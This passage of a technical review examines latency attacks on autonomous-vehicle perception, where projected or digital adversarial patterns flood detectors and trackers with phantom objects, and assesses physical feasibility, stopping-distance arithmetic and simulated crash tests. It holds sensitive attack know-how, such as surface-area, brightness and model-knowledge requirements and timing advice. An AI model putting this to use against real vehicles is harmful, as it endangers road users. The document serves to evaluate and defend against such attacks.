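| Jetson Nano | 0.13 | 4.38 | 7.17 | 8.10 |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 | 3.80 | 3.20 | 6.05 |
| RTX 2080 Ti (in the vehicle) | 0.06 | 1.52 | 1.79 | 3.00 |
| RTX 3070 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The longest delay therefore came from the Jetson Nano, a small low-power computer. The average delay on the two newest desktop cards was about 0.175 seconds, which exceeds the 0.1 seconds Muller and colleagues take as a safety limit, but not the 0.27 seconds at which their simulated car got into trouble. When a reviewer questioned the use of low-power hardware, Muller and colleagues replied that low-cost autonomous vehicles often use such computers, and that specialised ones such as Nvidia's DRIVE were outside the scope of their work.

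DetStorm's projector caused longer maximum delays than the simulation on all five devices, whereas *SlowPerception* lost most of its delay when tested in the physical world. Location may explain the difference. Two of DetStorm's published examples show the car turning towards a wall and parking in front of garage doors, both of which offer a large flat surface to project onto.

Several of DetStorm's numbers are hard to reconcile. In the simulation, the average increase on the 2080 Ti was 53 times the clean time. The paper gives a clean average of 0.06 seconds for the same dataset, which would make the increase more than 3 seconds per frame, but the longest delay in that simulation was 1.52 seconds. The numbers for the two Jetsons conflict in the same way. Perhaps the clean times come from different runs.

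It is also unclear how the phantoms caused such long delays. If a street normally has 10 objects in view, six times as many is only 60, while *SlowPerception* needed well over a thousand tracks to cause delays of about a second. The two papers also report different slow stages. Muller and colleagues attribute 41% of the total time to NMS and 42% to the tracker, averaged over their experiments. In *SlowPerception*'s car park test, NMS took 1 to 3 milliseconds and the tracker accounted for 99% of the delay.

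None of this proves that DetStorm's reported delays are wrong, and its average delay on the 2080 Ti is close to *SlowPerception*'s. But the EVADE team doubted that DetStorm would hold up and never tested it, so an independent test would be valuable.

### What the attacker needs on a street

The attacker needs a lot of surface area. In Muller and colleagues' tests, the number of phantoms reached only 20% of its peak when 82% of the picture was available, and 50% when 97% was. They conclude that at least half of the surroundings must be usable to cause a significant delay. That much may be available when a car faces a building, but usually not on an open road. *SlowPerception* also found that delay rises disproportionately with surface area, and lists projecting onto the road itself for future investigation.

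The pattern also has to be bright. DetStorm's strongest changes were on average 81% brighter than their surroundings, and 69% brighter at night. They are much more visible than the faint digital patterns in *TrackFlood*, and anyone nearby could notice a wall covered in flickering colours. Muller and colleagues tried to limit the brightness, while *SlowPerception* says it did not address stealth. DetStorm's published delays combine daytime and night-time attacks, so they don't show how much daylight weakens the attack.

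The attack's success also depends on the camera's distance and angle. Muller and colleagues projected a fixed pattern onto a wall and filmed it from 1, 2 and 3 metres away. The pattern worked from every angle at 3 metres but had no effect from most angles at 1 metre, because the camera picked up gaps and flaws in the projected image or couldn't fit the whole pattern in view. Their outdoor attacks covered distances of up to 8 metres. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 8 metres in 0.6 seconds, or 18 camera frames, which leaves little time to fill a tracker with phantoms. The attacker could follow the car with a projector on another vehicle, as both papers suggest, but would have to keep the pattern on suitable surfaces while both vehicles moved.

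Changing the software's settings gives only partial protection. When Muller and colleagues raised the detector's confidence threshold to 0.4, a third of the real objects disappeared along with phantoms, and at 0.6 all of both disappeared. A stricter overlap limit in NMS reduced the phantoms but still left several times the normal number of objects. The delay fell quickly once NMS accepted no more than 3,000 boxes, but Muller and colleagues argue that an attacker could then fill the list with phantoms and push out the real objects, which would be an attack on integrity instead.

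An attacker's biggest obstacle may be the need to know which detector the car uses. DetStorm's patterns caused no delay on any model they weren't made for, including other sizes of YOLOv5. A wrong guess could still be dangerous, because 63% of the patterns suppressed real objects and their tracks when transferred to other models.

*SlowPerception* claims better results against unknown detectors, but its evidence is weaker than it sounds. Patterns trained on YOLOv5 alone did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4. Patterns trained on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 together slowed both of those to several seconds per frame but did not slow YOLOv3, which took 0.025 seconds. The team slowed YOLOv3 only after adding it to the training set. An attacker can therefore target several candidate models at once, with some loss of strength, but the car's actual detector has to be among them. These were digital tests, so they don't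 show how much of the combined pattern's effect would survive projection. The trackers were easier targets, because the same patterns slowed all three even though the attacker didn't know their code.

Both teams used only a simulator to test how delayed software drives. They used recordings to measure the delays that real projections caused, and software processing a recording can finish one frame before it opens the next. As with *SlowTrack*, a live system would have to drop or queue the frames that arrive while it is still processing an earlier one, so the delay could be shorter or longer.

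The September 2026 survey by Gu and colleagues still lists physical delivery as an open challenge, and *TrackFlood*, from the same month, uses only digital patterns. Based on the tests so far, a slow car facing a wall in a dim car park and running a publicly available detector is a more plausible target than a fast car on an open road.

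## How late perception turns into a collision

When an attacker's pattern in front of the camera slows perception, the car is in danger only if it needs the late result to brake or steer and the delay is longer than the time it has to spare. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 15 metres during the delay that *SlowTrack* caused on the SORT tracker, and 36 centimetres during the largest delay in the Groundswell tests on NMS. These distances alone don't determine whether the car crashes, because the delay a car can tolerate ranges from under 200 milliseconds to a second or more, depending on the scene and the software.

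### A fooled component in an unaffected car

A component-level effect is a change in one module's output or running time. Researchers can measure it on recorded video. A system-level effect is a change in how the vehicle moves, such as a collision, a missed stop or needless emergency braking. Measuring it requires a closed loop, in which the software's commands move the vehicle and the movement changes what the camera records next. Ma and colleagues measure system-level effects by the crash rate, the share of runs that end in a crash.

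Attacks on correctness show how large the gap between the two can be. According to Jia and colleagues, an attack must succeed on over 98% of frames to erase a stop sign. That figure assumes a tracker that keeps lost objects for *R* = 60 frames, so fooling 59 of them (98.3%) is not enough. If an attack has a 98% chance of success on each frame, independent of the others, it has only a 30% chance of hiding the sign for 60 frames in a row. At 90% per frame, the chance falls to 0.2%.

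The number of frames that must be hidden depends on the tracker's settings, though. Jia and colleagues note that real systems usually use a smaller *R*, and at *R* = 5, which they also tested, five hidden frames are enough. They also developed an attack that misleads the tracker by hiding a car's real box and creating a false one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the real box is too far from the predicted position to match. On 20 driving clips, the attack needed two or three frames on average.

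Even that result is component-level, because the attack counted as a success once the tracker lost the object. With the recommended settings, the tracker needs 0.2 seconds to pick up the real car again. Jia and colleagues argue that this could cause a crash, but they didn't test it on a moving vehicle, real or simulated.

### From one stage to the whole pipeline

A latency attack has to get past a different margin, the pipeline's slack. If the stages run one after the other and the attack slows only one of them, the effect on the whole pipeline is:

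pipeline's relative increase = stage's share of clean time × stage's relative increase

The relative increase in latency is the time an attack adds divided by the time taken without it. Suppose a tracker normally takes 5 of a pipeline's 50 milliseconds, and an attack adds 20 times the tracker's normal time, or 100 milliseconds. The tracker's share of the pipeline's normal time is 0.1, so the pipeline's relative increase is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and it takes 150 milliseconds instead of 50.

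The same formula can be used to estimate the tracker's share of the pipeline's time. On SORT, Ma and colleagues report an increase of 225.5 for the tracking stage and 50.9 for the pipeline. Dividing the second by the first gives a share of about 23%, or 4.7 of the clean pipeline's 21 milliseconds. This assumes that the detector's time didn't change. If the attack also slowed NMS, the tracker's share was smaller.

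The same calculation for their other test combinations gives shares from about 2% for FairMOT on driving videos to 44% for BoT-SORT on pedestrian videos. In their survey, Gu and colleagues infer a share of "only a few percent" from the overall averages, which don't show this range.

They also rearrange the formula to find how many times as long the stage must take before the pipeline misses its deadline:

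slowdown factor > 1 + (*D* ÷ *T* − 1) ÷ *f*

Here *D* is the deadline, *T* is the pipeline's clean time and *f* is the stage's share. In the SORT pipeline, the tracker has to take about 3.5 times as long as normal to miss a 33-millisecond deadline, and about 18 times as long to miss a 100-millisecond one. If the tracker's share were 5% instead of 23%, it would have to take more than 12 times as long to miss even the 33-millisecond deadline.

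Share and slack are the first two of six conditions in the survey that determine whether a slow component makes the whole system fail.

| Condition | What matters | Example in a camera pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the critical path | How much of the clean time the slowed stage takes, and what has to wait for it | A tracker with a small share needs a larger slowdown |
| Slack | Whether the attack can add enough work to use it up | YOLOv8 can propose only about 8,000 boxes, which limits the delay in NMS |
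| Existing caps | Whether a limit turns the delay into lost data | A cap on boxes saves time but may discard a real pedestrian |
| Accumulation | Whether work carries over to later frames | Lost tracks stay in the pool |
| Shared resources | Whether other software needs the same processor | Planning may slow down along with perception |
| Fallback policy | What the car does when a result is late | A safe stop turns a possible crash into an obstruction |

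The critical path is the slowest chain of dependent steps between the sensor and the brakes. For example, a car might process camera images in 60 milliseconds and laser scans in 80, in parallel, and then combine the results. An attack that adds up to 20 milliseconds to the camera processing causes no delay, because the car has to wait for the laser scan anyway. An attack that adds 137 milliseconds delays the combined result by 117.

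Accumulated tracks can also prolong an attack's effect after the pattern has gone. ByteTrack keeps lost tracks for up to 30 frames, which is normally one second. If each frame takes 176 milliseconds, as in the attack on the Jetson, 30 frames take about five seconds. Recovery would probably be somewhat faster, since the tracker speeds up as old tracks expire.

The survey's evidence for the condition on shared resources comes from cloud services and language-model servers rather than cars. In one case, an attack roughly doubled the demand on a shared server, and the slowest 1% of other users' requests took between 2.3 and 12.8 times as long. A car's computer that is already close to its limit could slow down in the same way, but the camera attacks in the survey did not test this.

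### From delay to distance

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, give the standard formula for stopping distance with a delay:

stopping distance = *v*² ÷ 2*a* + *v* × *L*

Here *v* is the speed, *a* is the braking deceleration and *L* is the time between sensing and acting. The first term is the distance the car covers while braking, and the second is the distance it covers before the brakes take effect. An attack that adds to *L* increases only the second term.

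A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 16.1 metres to stop. Suppose that, without the attack, it would stop just short of a stationary obstacle. The attack on SORT delays braking by 1.06 seconds, during which the car covers 14.7 metres. That leaves 1.4 metres for braking, so the car hits the obstacle at about 48 km/h.

The table repeats the calculation for two shorter delays, and for a gap with 2 metres to spare.

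| Attack and hardware | Extra delay | Extra distance | Impact speed, nothing to spare | Impact speed, 2 m to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundswell on NMS, RTX 3090 | 26 ms | 0.36 m | 7 km/h | Stops in time |
| *SlowTrack*-style attack on ByteTrack, Jetson AGX Orin | 137 ms | 1.9 m | 17 km/h | Stops in time |
| *SlowTrack* on SORT, RTX 2080 Ti | 1.06 s | 14.7 m | 48 km/h | 44 km/h |

These examples only illustrate the arithmetic, and no one has tested these attacks on a car in this situation. The impact speeds for the two shorter delays depend entirely on the assumption that the car had no spare stopping distance. An extra 2 metres would prevent both collisions but would hardly change the impact speed for the longest delay.

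Driving more slowly doesn't necessarily help if the gap shrinks to match. Below about 46 km/h, a car with just enough room to stop covers its whole braking distance during the extra 1.06 seconds of delay, so it hits the obstacle before it starts to brake.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation treats the delay as a single pause, but new frames keep arriving while the software is busy. If SORT takes 1,082 milliseconds per frame and the camera delivers 30 frames a second, software that queues every frame finishes the tenth after 10.8 seconds, when that frame is 10.5 seconds old.

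If the software drops the waiting frames and takes the newest one, the delay stops growing. Each result is about 1.1 seconds old when it arrives, and the car relies on it for another 1.1 seconds until the next one. A pedestrian who steps out just after the camera has taken a frame could go unnoticed for about 2.2 seconds, twice the delay used in the calculation. The survey recommends that, where appropriate, researchers report the age of information, which is the time since the camera took the newest frame that the software has finished processing.

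New objects can take longer still, because many trackers wait for several detections before they confirm a track. Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Zhuyi*, include this in a model of how slowly a car can safely process its camera frames. They calculate the reaction time as:

reaction time = *l* + *K* × (*l* − *l*₀)

Here *l* is the latency being considered, *l*₀ is the system's current latency and *K* is the number of frames it needs to confirm an object. They set *K* to 5, so each added millisecond of latency lengthens the reaction time by six milliseconds. The 137 milliseconds added on the Jetson would then delay the reaction by 0.82 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 11.4 metres. If the car would otherwise have stopped just short of the obstacle, its impact speed would rise from 17 to 42 km/h. Software that confirms an obvious obstacle from one frame would avoid most of this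 delay.

For an object that the car already tracks, the calculation may instead exaggerate the danger, because the tracker predicts where the object should be. A late picture does little harm if the car ahead keeps a steady speed and the software allows for the picture's age. If that car brakes at 6 m/s², a prediction of constant speed is wrong by 6 centimetres after 137 milliseconds and by 3.4 metres after 1.06 seconds. The error grows with the square of the delay, so prediction works well only for short delays.

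In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Overload*, gave a simulated car this kind of prediction. They attacked Pix2Seq, a detector that lists objects one after another until it produces an end marker, by making that marker less likely. Processing a frame normally took 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, but took about 3.2 seconds under attack. In a 40-second drive, the car would get 12 or 13 results instead of 400.

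According to one study, a car's controller usually predicts only about 2 seconds ahead, so it can't compensate for a delay of 3.2 seconds. The car collided in all 40 of the study's car-following runs, but the attack also falsified detections, so the delay may not have been the only cause.

While a car waits for new perception results, it can keep following its last plan. If it was already slowing for a junction, the delay may have no effect. Chen and colleagues describe three possible outcomes of a delay in their traffic-light tests: the car runs a red light, starts late on green, or behaves normally because the light hasn't changed. Their light was green for 20 seconds and red for 15. With a constant delay of 3.2 seconds, the car would mistake red for green for 3.2 seconds of each 35-second cycle, or 9% of the time.

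### How soon a car needs the result

Papers on latency attacks often use 33 milliseconds (the camera's frame interval) or 100 milliseconds as the deadline, but neither is a general safety limit. In *TrackShield*, Gu and colleagues give 33 to 100 milliseconds as a common range, depending on the workload and the system's design. According to *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022), developers usually base deadlines on the longest running time they have observed. A deadline based on the computer's speed may have little to do with how quickly the car must react to avoid a collision.

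The stopping-distance formula gives the time a car has to react, which depends on its speed, its braking and its distance from the obstacle. At 50 km/h with braking at 6 m/s², a car has 1 second if the obstacle is 30 metres away, 0.28 seconds at 20 metres and no time at 16 metres. Perception, planning and the brakes' response all have to fit into that time.

*Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving* (2021) therefore applies the deadline to the whole path from sensor to actuator and adjusts that deadline to the car's speed. A system can finish every individual task on time and still miss this overall deadline.

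Hsiao and colleagues, of Nvidia and Harvard, ran Nvidia's driving software in simulation at rates from 1 to 30 frames a second to find the lowest rate that avoided a collision in each of nine scenarios. Five of the scenarios appear below.

| Scenario | Car's speed | Lowest safe frame rate | Time between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle | 32 km/h | 2 per second | 500 ms |
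| The same, at a higher speed | 64 km/h | 6 per second | 167 ms |
| Another car cuts in close ahead | 97 km/h | 3 per second | 333 ms |
| Another car cuts in further ahead | 113 km/h | Under 1 per second | Over 1 s |
| Car 50 metres ahead brakes to a stop | 113 km/h | Under 1 per second | Over 1 s |

Doubling the speed in the first scenario tripled the required frame rate, but the two fastest cars in the table needed the fewest frames. How big the gap was and how suddenly the hazard appeared mattered at least as much as speed. The requirement also differed between cameras. When the obstacle appeared at 64 km/h, the front camera had 167 milliseconds in the model at the tightest moments, and the side cameras had at least 500.

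Hsiao and colleagues also varied the speeds in their model while keeping the available distance at 30 metres. At city speeds, two frames a second were enough to avoid a collision. Many combinations of a fast car and a slow obstacle led to a collision at any frame rate, and only a few needed 15 frames a second or more to avoid one. Extra delay therefore turns a safe stop into a crash only in a limited set of situations.

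These results may make cars look more tolerant of late perception than they are. The model leaves out objects that the car hasn't detected yet, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The simulations also used a lower frame rate rather than an attack, so the software had no phantom objects to process.

Weng and Yun found that a different design tolerated much less delay. They tested a single neural network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. In a simulator, they delayed each new command by holding the previous one. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 11 of 12 runs in every configuration and had collisions in at most three. Collisions increased sharply at 150 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, it completed at most one run and had collisions in at least ten.

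Braking distance alone probably doesn't explain such a sharp change, since a car at 50 km/h covers less than 3 metres in 200 milliseconds. Weng and Yun point out that delay also makes steering less stable, because each correction is for a position the car has already left. For delays of 100 milliseconds or more, they also lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so at a nominal 200 milliseconds the car acted on images 200 to 400 milliseconds old.

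At a total of about 176 milliseconds per frame, the attack on the Jetson would leave the car with 5.7 frames a second, just below the six that the hardest scenario in the table required and well above the requirement in the others. In Weng and Yun's car, a similar delay would fall in the range where collisions became common. Groundswell's 41 milliseconds would be within both limits, while *SlowTrack*'s 1.08 seconds on SORT would be far too slow for Weng and Yun's car and for the first three scenarios in the table.

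An attacker who can choose the place and time is more likely to cause a collision than these scenarios suggest. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best attack requires carefully choosing both how strong the delay is and when it begins.

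## Crash tests in simulated driving stacks

Four teams have tested a simulated car with slowed perception, and each reports that the car crashed, braked dangerously or ignored a stop sign almost every time. In two of these tests, the researchers measured a delay on recorded video and then delayed the simulated car's perception by that amount, without giving the driving software an altered image. Their results are good evidence that a delay of about a second is dangerous at city speeds, but much weaker evidence that an altered image could cause such a delay in a moving car.

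### The stacks and the simulators

A closed-loop test connects a driving stack to a simulator, which supplies the sensor data and moves the car. Apollo is a complete driving stack that the Chinese internet company Baidu has published as open source since 2017. Autoware is another open-source stack. Researchers often connect stacks like these to the simulators CARLA and LGSVL (from LG Electronics).

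| Test | Stack and simulator | Sensors | Source of the delay | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SlowTrack* | Apollo in LGSVL | Not stated | Measured on recorded videos, then injected | 76 crashes in 80 runs |
| *SlowPerception* | Apollo in LGSVL, and a second stack in CARLA | Not stated | Measured on videos of projected patterns, then injected | 28 collisions in 30 runs, 30 stop-sign violations in 30 |
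| DetStorm | Autoware in CARLA | Camera and lidar | Several delay patterns, produced in an unspecified way | Hard braking in clear weather, collisions in rain |
| Attack on Pix2Seq | The team's own stack in CARLA | Cameras, with correct distances supplied | The detector processed attacked images | 40 collisions in 40 runs |

Some of this software is old. LG suspended active development of LGSVL in January 2022, nearly two years before *SlowTrack* appeared. Ma and colleagues cite Apollo's public code as of 2023 but don't name a version. The attack on Pix2Seq became public in 2025, but the manuscript dates from August 2023 and uses a prediction formula from Autoware.AI, since replaced by a newer generation of Autoware.

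### SlowTrack on Apollo

Ma and colleagues simulated a 2017 Lincoln MKZ on a map of Borregas Avenue, a street in California. They tested two scenarios, one in which another vehicle changes lanes and one at an intersection with a stop sign. They used latency injection, adding a measured delay to Apollo's perception instead of feeding it attacked images.

Each scenario was run ten times for every combination of attack and perception pipeline. Without an attack, the car never crashed. The table lists the crashes in each set of ten runs, ordered by average time per frame under attack. These times come from pedestrian videos processed on an RTX 2080 Ti.

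| Time per frame | Attack | Pipeline | Crashes, lane change | Crashes, stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 188 ms | *Phantom Sponges* | ByteTrack | 0 | 0 |
| 199 ms | *Phantom Sponges* | SORT | 1 | 2 |
| 359 ms | *Phantom Sponges* | FairMOT | 2 | 2 |
| 411 ms | *Overload* | SORT | 3 | 4 |
| 427 ms | *Overload* | ByteTrack | 4 | 4 |
| 621 ms | *SlowTrack* | ByteTrack | 8 | 9 |
| 914 ms | *Overload* | FairMOT | 4 | 4 |
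| 1,082 ms | *SlowTrack* | SORT | 10 | 9 |
| 1,731 ms | *SlowTrack* | FairMOT | 10 | 10 |
| 2,460 ms | *Phantom Sponges* | BoT-SORT | 4 | 5 |
| 3,195 ms | *Overload* | BoT-SORT | 5 | 5 |
| 4,101 ms | *SlowTrack* | BoT-SORT | 10 | 10 |

*SlowTrack* caused a crash in 95% of its runs, compared with 20% for *Phantom Sponges* and 41% for *Overload*. The abstract's figure of "around 30%" for existing attacks is the average of the latter two.

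*SlowTrack* caused at least eight crashes in every set of ten runs, so no average of the table can produce the 70% in the paper's introduction. The lower number may be left over from an earlier draft. The instructions that Ma and colleagues published with their code don't resolve the discrepancy, since they cover attacks on ByteTrack and don't mention Apollo or LGSVL. *Demo*, a one-page plan by Ma, Wang and colleagues for a live demonstration in February 2024, lists the same map, car and scenarios. It repeats the paper's abstract almost word for word but leaves out both crash rates.

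Ten runs are also very few. If the true crash rate were 69%, ten crashes in a row would still happen about one time in 40, which is the usual limit for a 95% confidence interval. By the same calculation, ten runs without a crash are compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. The 80 runs together give a narrower range, roughly 88% to 99%, but they cover only two scenes. Repeating a scene shows how much its outcome varies, but not how often the same delay would cause a crash in ordinary traffic.

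### Crash rates that don't follow the delay

Ma and colleagues probably injected each pipeline's own processing times, although they write that they modelled the delay on SORT's times because SORT is a representative tracker. Their results cover four pipelines. If they had used SORT's times throughout, the four sets of results would be repeats of the same experiment, and *Phantom Sponges* should have had about the same crash rate in each. However, it caused nine crashes in 20 runs with BoT-SORT and none in 20 with ByteTrack. The sentence about SORT may apply only to part of the test.

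Even then, the results are hard to explain by the average delay. Up to about 0.6 seconds, the number of crashes rises with the time per frame. Above that, the number depends more on which attack supposedly caused the delay. *SlowTrack* on FairMOT took 1.7 seconds per frame and caused a crash in all 20 runs, while *Phantom Sponges* on BoT-SORT took 2.5 seconds and caused nine crashes. If the true crash rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. *Overload* on BoT-SORT took 3.2 seconds and caused ten crashes in 20 runs, while *SlowTrack* on ByteTrack caused 17 with a fifth of that time per frame.

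This is odd because Apollo never received the attacked images, so two equal delays should have the same effect on the car, whichever attack caused them.

The delays may have varied a lot from one video to another. If *Overload* slowed BoT-SORT to about six seconds per frame on half the videos and had almost no effect on the others, the average would be about three seconds, but the car would crash in only about half the runs. The published averages don't show how much the delay varied between videos, and neither does the close agreement among the five repeated timings.

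The times from driving videos don't resolve the problem either. *Overload* increased BoT-SORT's time by 30.6 times the clean time on those videos, compared with 19.5 times on the pedestrian videos. The delay should therefore have been at least as dangerous on the driving videos.

The paper also doesn't report when the delay began in each run, how fast the car was going, or whether Apollo received late results for every frame or skipped some. All of these could affect the outcome. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that *SlowTrack*'s delays are more dangerous than those from earlier attacks, but it doesn't show how long a delay must be to cause a crash.

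### What latency injection leaves out

One reason to inject the delay is that a detector may respond differently to simulated images than to real ones, so an attack that works on recorded video could fail in the simulator for reasons unrelated to driving. *SlowPerception* gives a similar justification. Injection also separates the delay from the false detections that come with it. If the car crashes when perception is late but otherwise correct, the delay must have caused the crash.

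However, a real attack adds phantom objects as well as delay, and these might make the car stop. *SlowPerception* argues that the many false tracks created by earlier attacks could make the car stop before it crashes. In that case, an experiment that injects only the delay would overestimate the number of collisions, but it would underestimate the number if the attack also hid the vehicle that the car was about to hit. The effect could also differ between scenarios, since phantoms on the road ahead might cause braking while phantoms on a building beside it might not.

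To separate the effect of delay from the other effects of the attacked images, researchers would need to compare four conditions: a normal run, a run with delay alone, a run with attacked images but no added delay, and a run with both. A simulator makes the third condition possible because it can pause until perception has finished. None of the four teams reports this comparison.

Injecting the delay also makes the attack easier than it would be on the road, because it assumes that the attack keeps working however the car moves. *SlowTrack* calculates its perturbations for an existing video, but in a closed loop the attacker can't know the frames in advance. If the car brakes early, objects in the picture won't be where the attacker expected them.

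The delays were also measured on pipelines that combine public detectors and trackers, not on Apollo's own perception modules. Ma and colleagues justify this by saying that driving systems such as Apollo generally use trackers like SORT. But trackers of the same general type can run at very different speeds under attack, as the earlier timings for SORT and ByteTrack show.

The results also depend on whether Apollo had lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and doesn't depend on the camera. Neither *SlowTrack* nor *SlowPerception* states whether it did. Lidar results that arrived on time should have given the car another way to detect the vehicle in front of it. So either the car had no working lidar or the injected delay also held back the lidar results, unless Apollo failed to act on results that arrived on time. An attack on camera images wouldn't directly slow lidar processing,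 though the two may share a computer.

### SlowPerception at three speeds

*SlowPerception* used the same method with the delays from its projector attack. The team injected the average time per frame for OC-SORT, the fastest of its three trackers under attack, which makes the test somewhat conservative. That average was about 0.94 seconds, compared with 0.10 seconds for the projected version of *Phantom Sponges* and 0.19 seconds for that of *SlowTrack*.

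In the first scenario, a vehicle merges into the lane of a car driven by Apollo, and Apollo has to brake or change lanes to avoid it. The second scenario runs in CARLA and uses PASS, a platform for testing the security of driving systems. The car approaches a stop sign, and the attack succeeds if the car fails to obey it. The team ran each test ten times at three speeds, on a simulated sunny day.

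| Scenario and outcome | Attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, collisions | *Phantom Sponges* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane change, collisions | *SlowTrack* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane change, collisions | *SlowPerception* | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop sign, violations | *Phantom Sponges* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop sign, violations | *SlowTrack* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stop sign, violations | *SlowPerception* | 10 | 10 | 10 |

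The survey by Gu and colleagues calls the 97% average for *SlowPerception* a collision rate, but half of the runs measured stop-sign violations, which can occur without a collision. For collisions alone, the rate is 28 out of 30, or 93%.

The paper's text gives 0% for both older attacks, but its table includes two violations for *SlowTrack*. The text also attributes the attacks' failure to delays of only about 0.3 seconds. That is roughly their average delay across all three trackers, but the test used OC-SORT, on which their delays were shorter.

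The two papers support the idea that whether an attack causes a crash depends on the length of the delay. The attack that caused crashes in 95% of runs in its original digital form succeeded in only 3% with the delays from its projected version. *Phantom Sponges* caused delays of about 0.2 seconds per frame on SORT and ByteTrack, and only three crashes in 40 runs.

The experiment's weak point is that it takes the 0.94-second delay from car park videos and applies it to a simulated car driving at 25 to 35 mph. The delay measurement and the simulation may each be sound, but nobody has shown that a projector can cause the same delay at those speeds. An attacker would also need to cause the delay just as another vehicle merged in front of the car.

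### DetStorm and the second sensor

Muller and colleagues tested DetStorm in CARLA on Autoware, using both camera and lidar, whereas openpilot and some other systems rely only on cameras. They chose Autoware because its developers describe it as fully autonomous. In their scenario, a stationary vehicle blocks an intersection, and a roadside attacker projects patterns onto the vehicle.

In tests of several versions of the attack with different delays, Autoware's camera perception froze and failed to detect the stationary vehicle whenever the delay reached 0.27 seconds. In clear weather, the lidar detected the vehicle at the last moment, and the car avoided a collision by braking at 26.2 ft/s² (about 8 m/s²), nearly twice the US Federal Highway Administration's limit for safe braking. In simulated rain, the lidar data were too noisy to reveal the vehicle, and the car crashed every time.

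With a second sensor, the car therefore made an emergency stop instead of colliding, at least in good weather. Muller and colleagues point out that fog, snow, dust, strong vibration or interference from other lidars could produce similar noise. Hard braking can also be dangerous on a wet or icy road, or if another vehicle is following closely.

The paper presents this as a case study with a few examples. It doesn't give the car's speed or the number of runs, so "100% of the time" could mean five runs or fifty. It is also unclear whether Autoware processed the projected patterns in the simulator or whether the team injected the delays.

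The threshold of 0.27 seconds is surprisingly low, since a car travelling at 30 mph covers only 3.6 metres in that time and the late camera result should still arrive. Autoware may reject camera results that are too old, or be unable to match them with data from other sensors, in which case the threshold is specific to that software configuration. This is more likely than the explanation from Muller and colleagues, that a collision becomes unavoidable once the delay reaches the time to collision (the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's approach speed). A car 0.27 seconds from an obstacle can't stop in time even without a delay.

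Results from other stacks also suggest that there is no single threshold. The car that Weng and Yun tested collided in most runs at 200 milliseconds. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Apollo crashed in only 20% of runs with *Phantom Sponges* on FairMOT, at 359 milliseconds per frame. The scenarios, speeds and methods differ, so these numbers don't show which stack is safest, but a delay that caused a crash in one stack may not cause one in another.

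DetStorm's scenario also seems poorly suited to the attack. The attack needs at least half of the surroundings as a projection surface, but a stationary vehicle at an intersection fills only a small part of the camera image until the car is very close to it. The case study doesn't report how much delay the patterns on that vehicle caused at different distances, so it doesn't show that the attacker could cause even a 0.27-second delay early enough.

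### Running the attacked detector in the loop

The attack on Pix2Seq comes closest to a complete test, because the detector itself caused the delay by processing attacked images while the car was driving. Chen and colleagues used CARLA to generate the camera images and SUMO, a traffic simulator, to control the other vehicles and the traffic lights. They connected both to their own perception, prediction and control modules through the Robot Operating System (ROS), which passes data between a robot's programs.

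Their car has to follow another vehicle and keep at least two metres behind it. At each step, its controller plans the accelerations that minimise a weighted sum of four terms:

- the squared distance to the point behind the other vehicle, which encourages the car to get there quickly
- the squared difference between the car's speed and the normal speed of the road
- the squared acceleration, which makes the ride more comfortable
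- a safety term based on how long each vehicle would take to reach that point

If late information still places the vehicle ahead far away, the first two terms of this calculation favour driving on. In one example, an overhead view shows that the cars have already collided while the detector's output still shows the other vehicle at a distance.

The car crashed in all 40 runs under attack and in none of the normal runs. With that many runs, the true crash rate under attack in this scenario is unlikely to be below about 91%. The attack delayed every frame, raising the average delay to about 3.2 seconds.

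Chen and colleagues also tested traffic lights. They show an example in which the car stops at a red light without the attack but drives through it under attack. They don't report how often this happened, so the 100% figure applies only to the car-following test.

This experiment avoids the main weakness of latency injection, but unlike latency injection, it doesn't isolate the effect of delay. The attack also falsified the detections, and Chen and colleagues didn't run a version with the false detections and no delay, so they can't tell how many of the 40 crashes the delay caused. It probably caused most of them, because it lasted 3.2 seconds.

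The bigger problem is how far the set-up differs from an actual vehicle. The attack depends on Pix2Seq listing objects one after another. The detectors in Apollo and Autoware don't work this way, so the result doesn't carry over to attacks on NMS or the tracker. The test also models only movement along the lane, so it can't show whether the car could have steered around the obstacle. The simulated car used only its cameras to find other vehicles, but the researchers assumed it knew the correct distance to each one it detected.

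### Attacks through radio messages

Two further studies tested attacks on messages between vehicles, not on camera images, but they help show what a more complete test could look like.

*CP-FREEZER* (2025) describes a latency attack on cooperative perception, in which cars share sensor data by radio. The attacker sends data manipulated so that the receiving car takes much longer to combine them with its own. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the attack raised the time per frame to more than three seconds and succeeded in every trial on a real vehicle testbed. The survey doesn't mention any collisions. An attacker who can send data directly to the car's software avoids the problems of light, distance and viewing angle that make camera attacks difficult.

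*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) used a closed-loop simulation of many vehicles that exchange messages. There were 66 collisions without an attack, 65 when the attacker flooded the network with 234,637 messages, and 105 when the attacker instead sent false information about speed and movement, an increase of 59% over the run without an attack. False information was therefore more dangerous than flooding in this simulation, but the flood was an ordinary denial-of-service attack and may not have delayed perception as a latency attack does.

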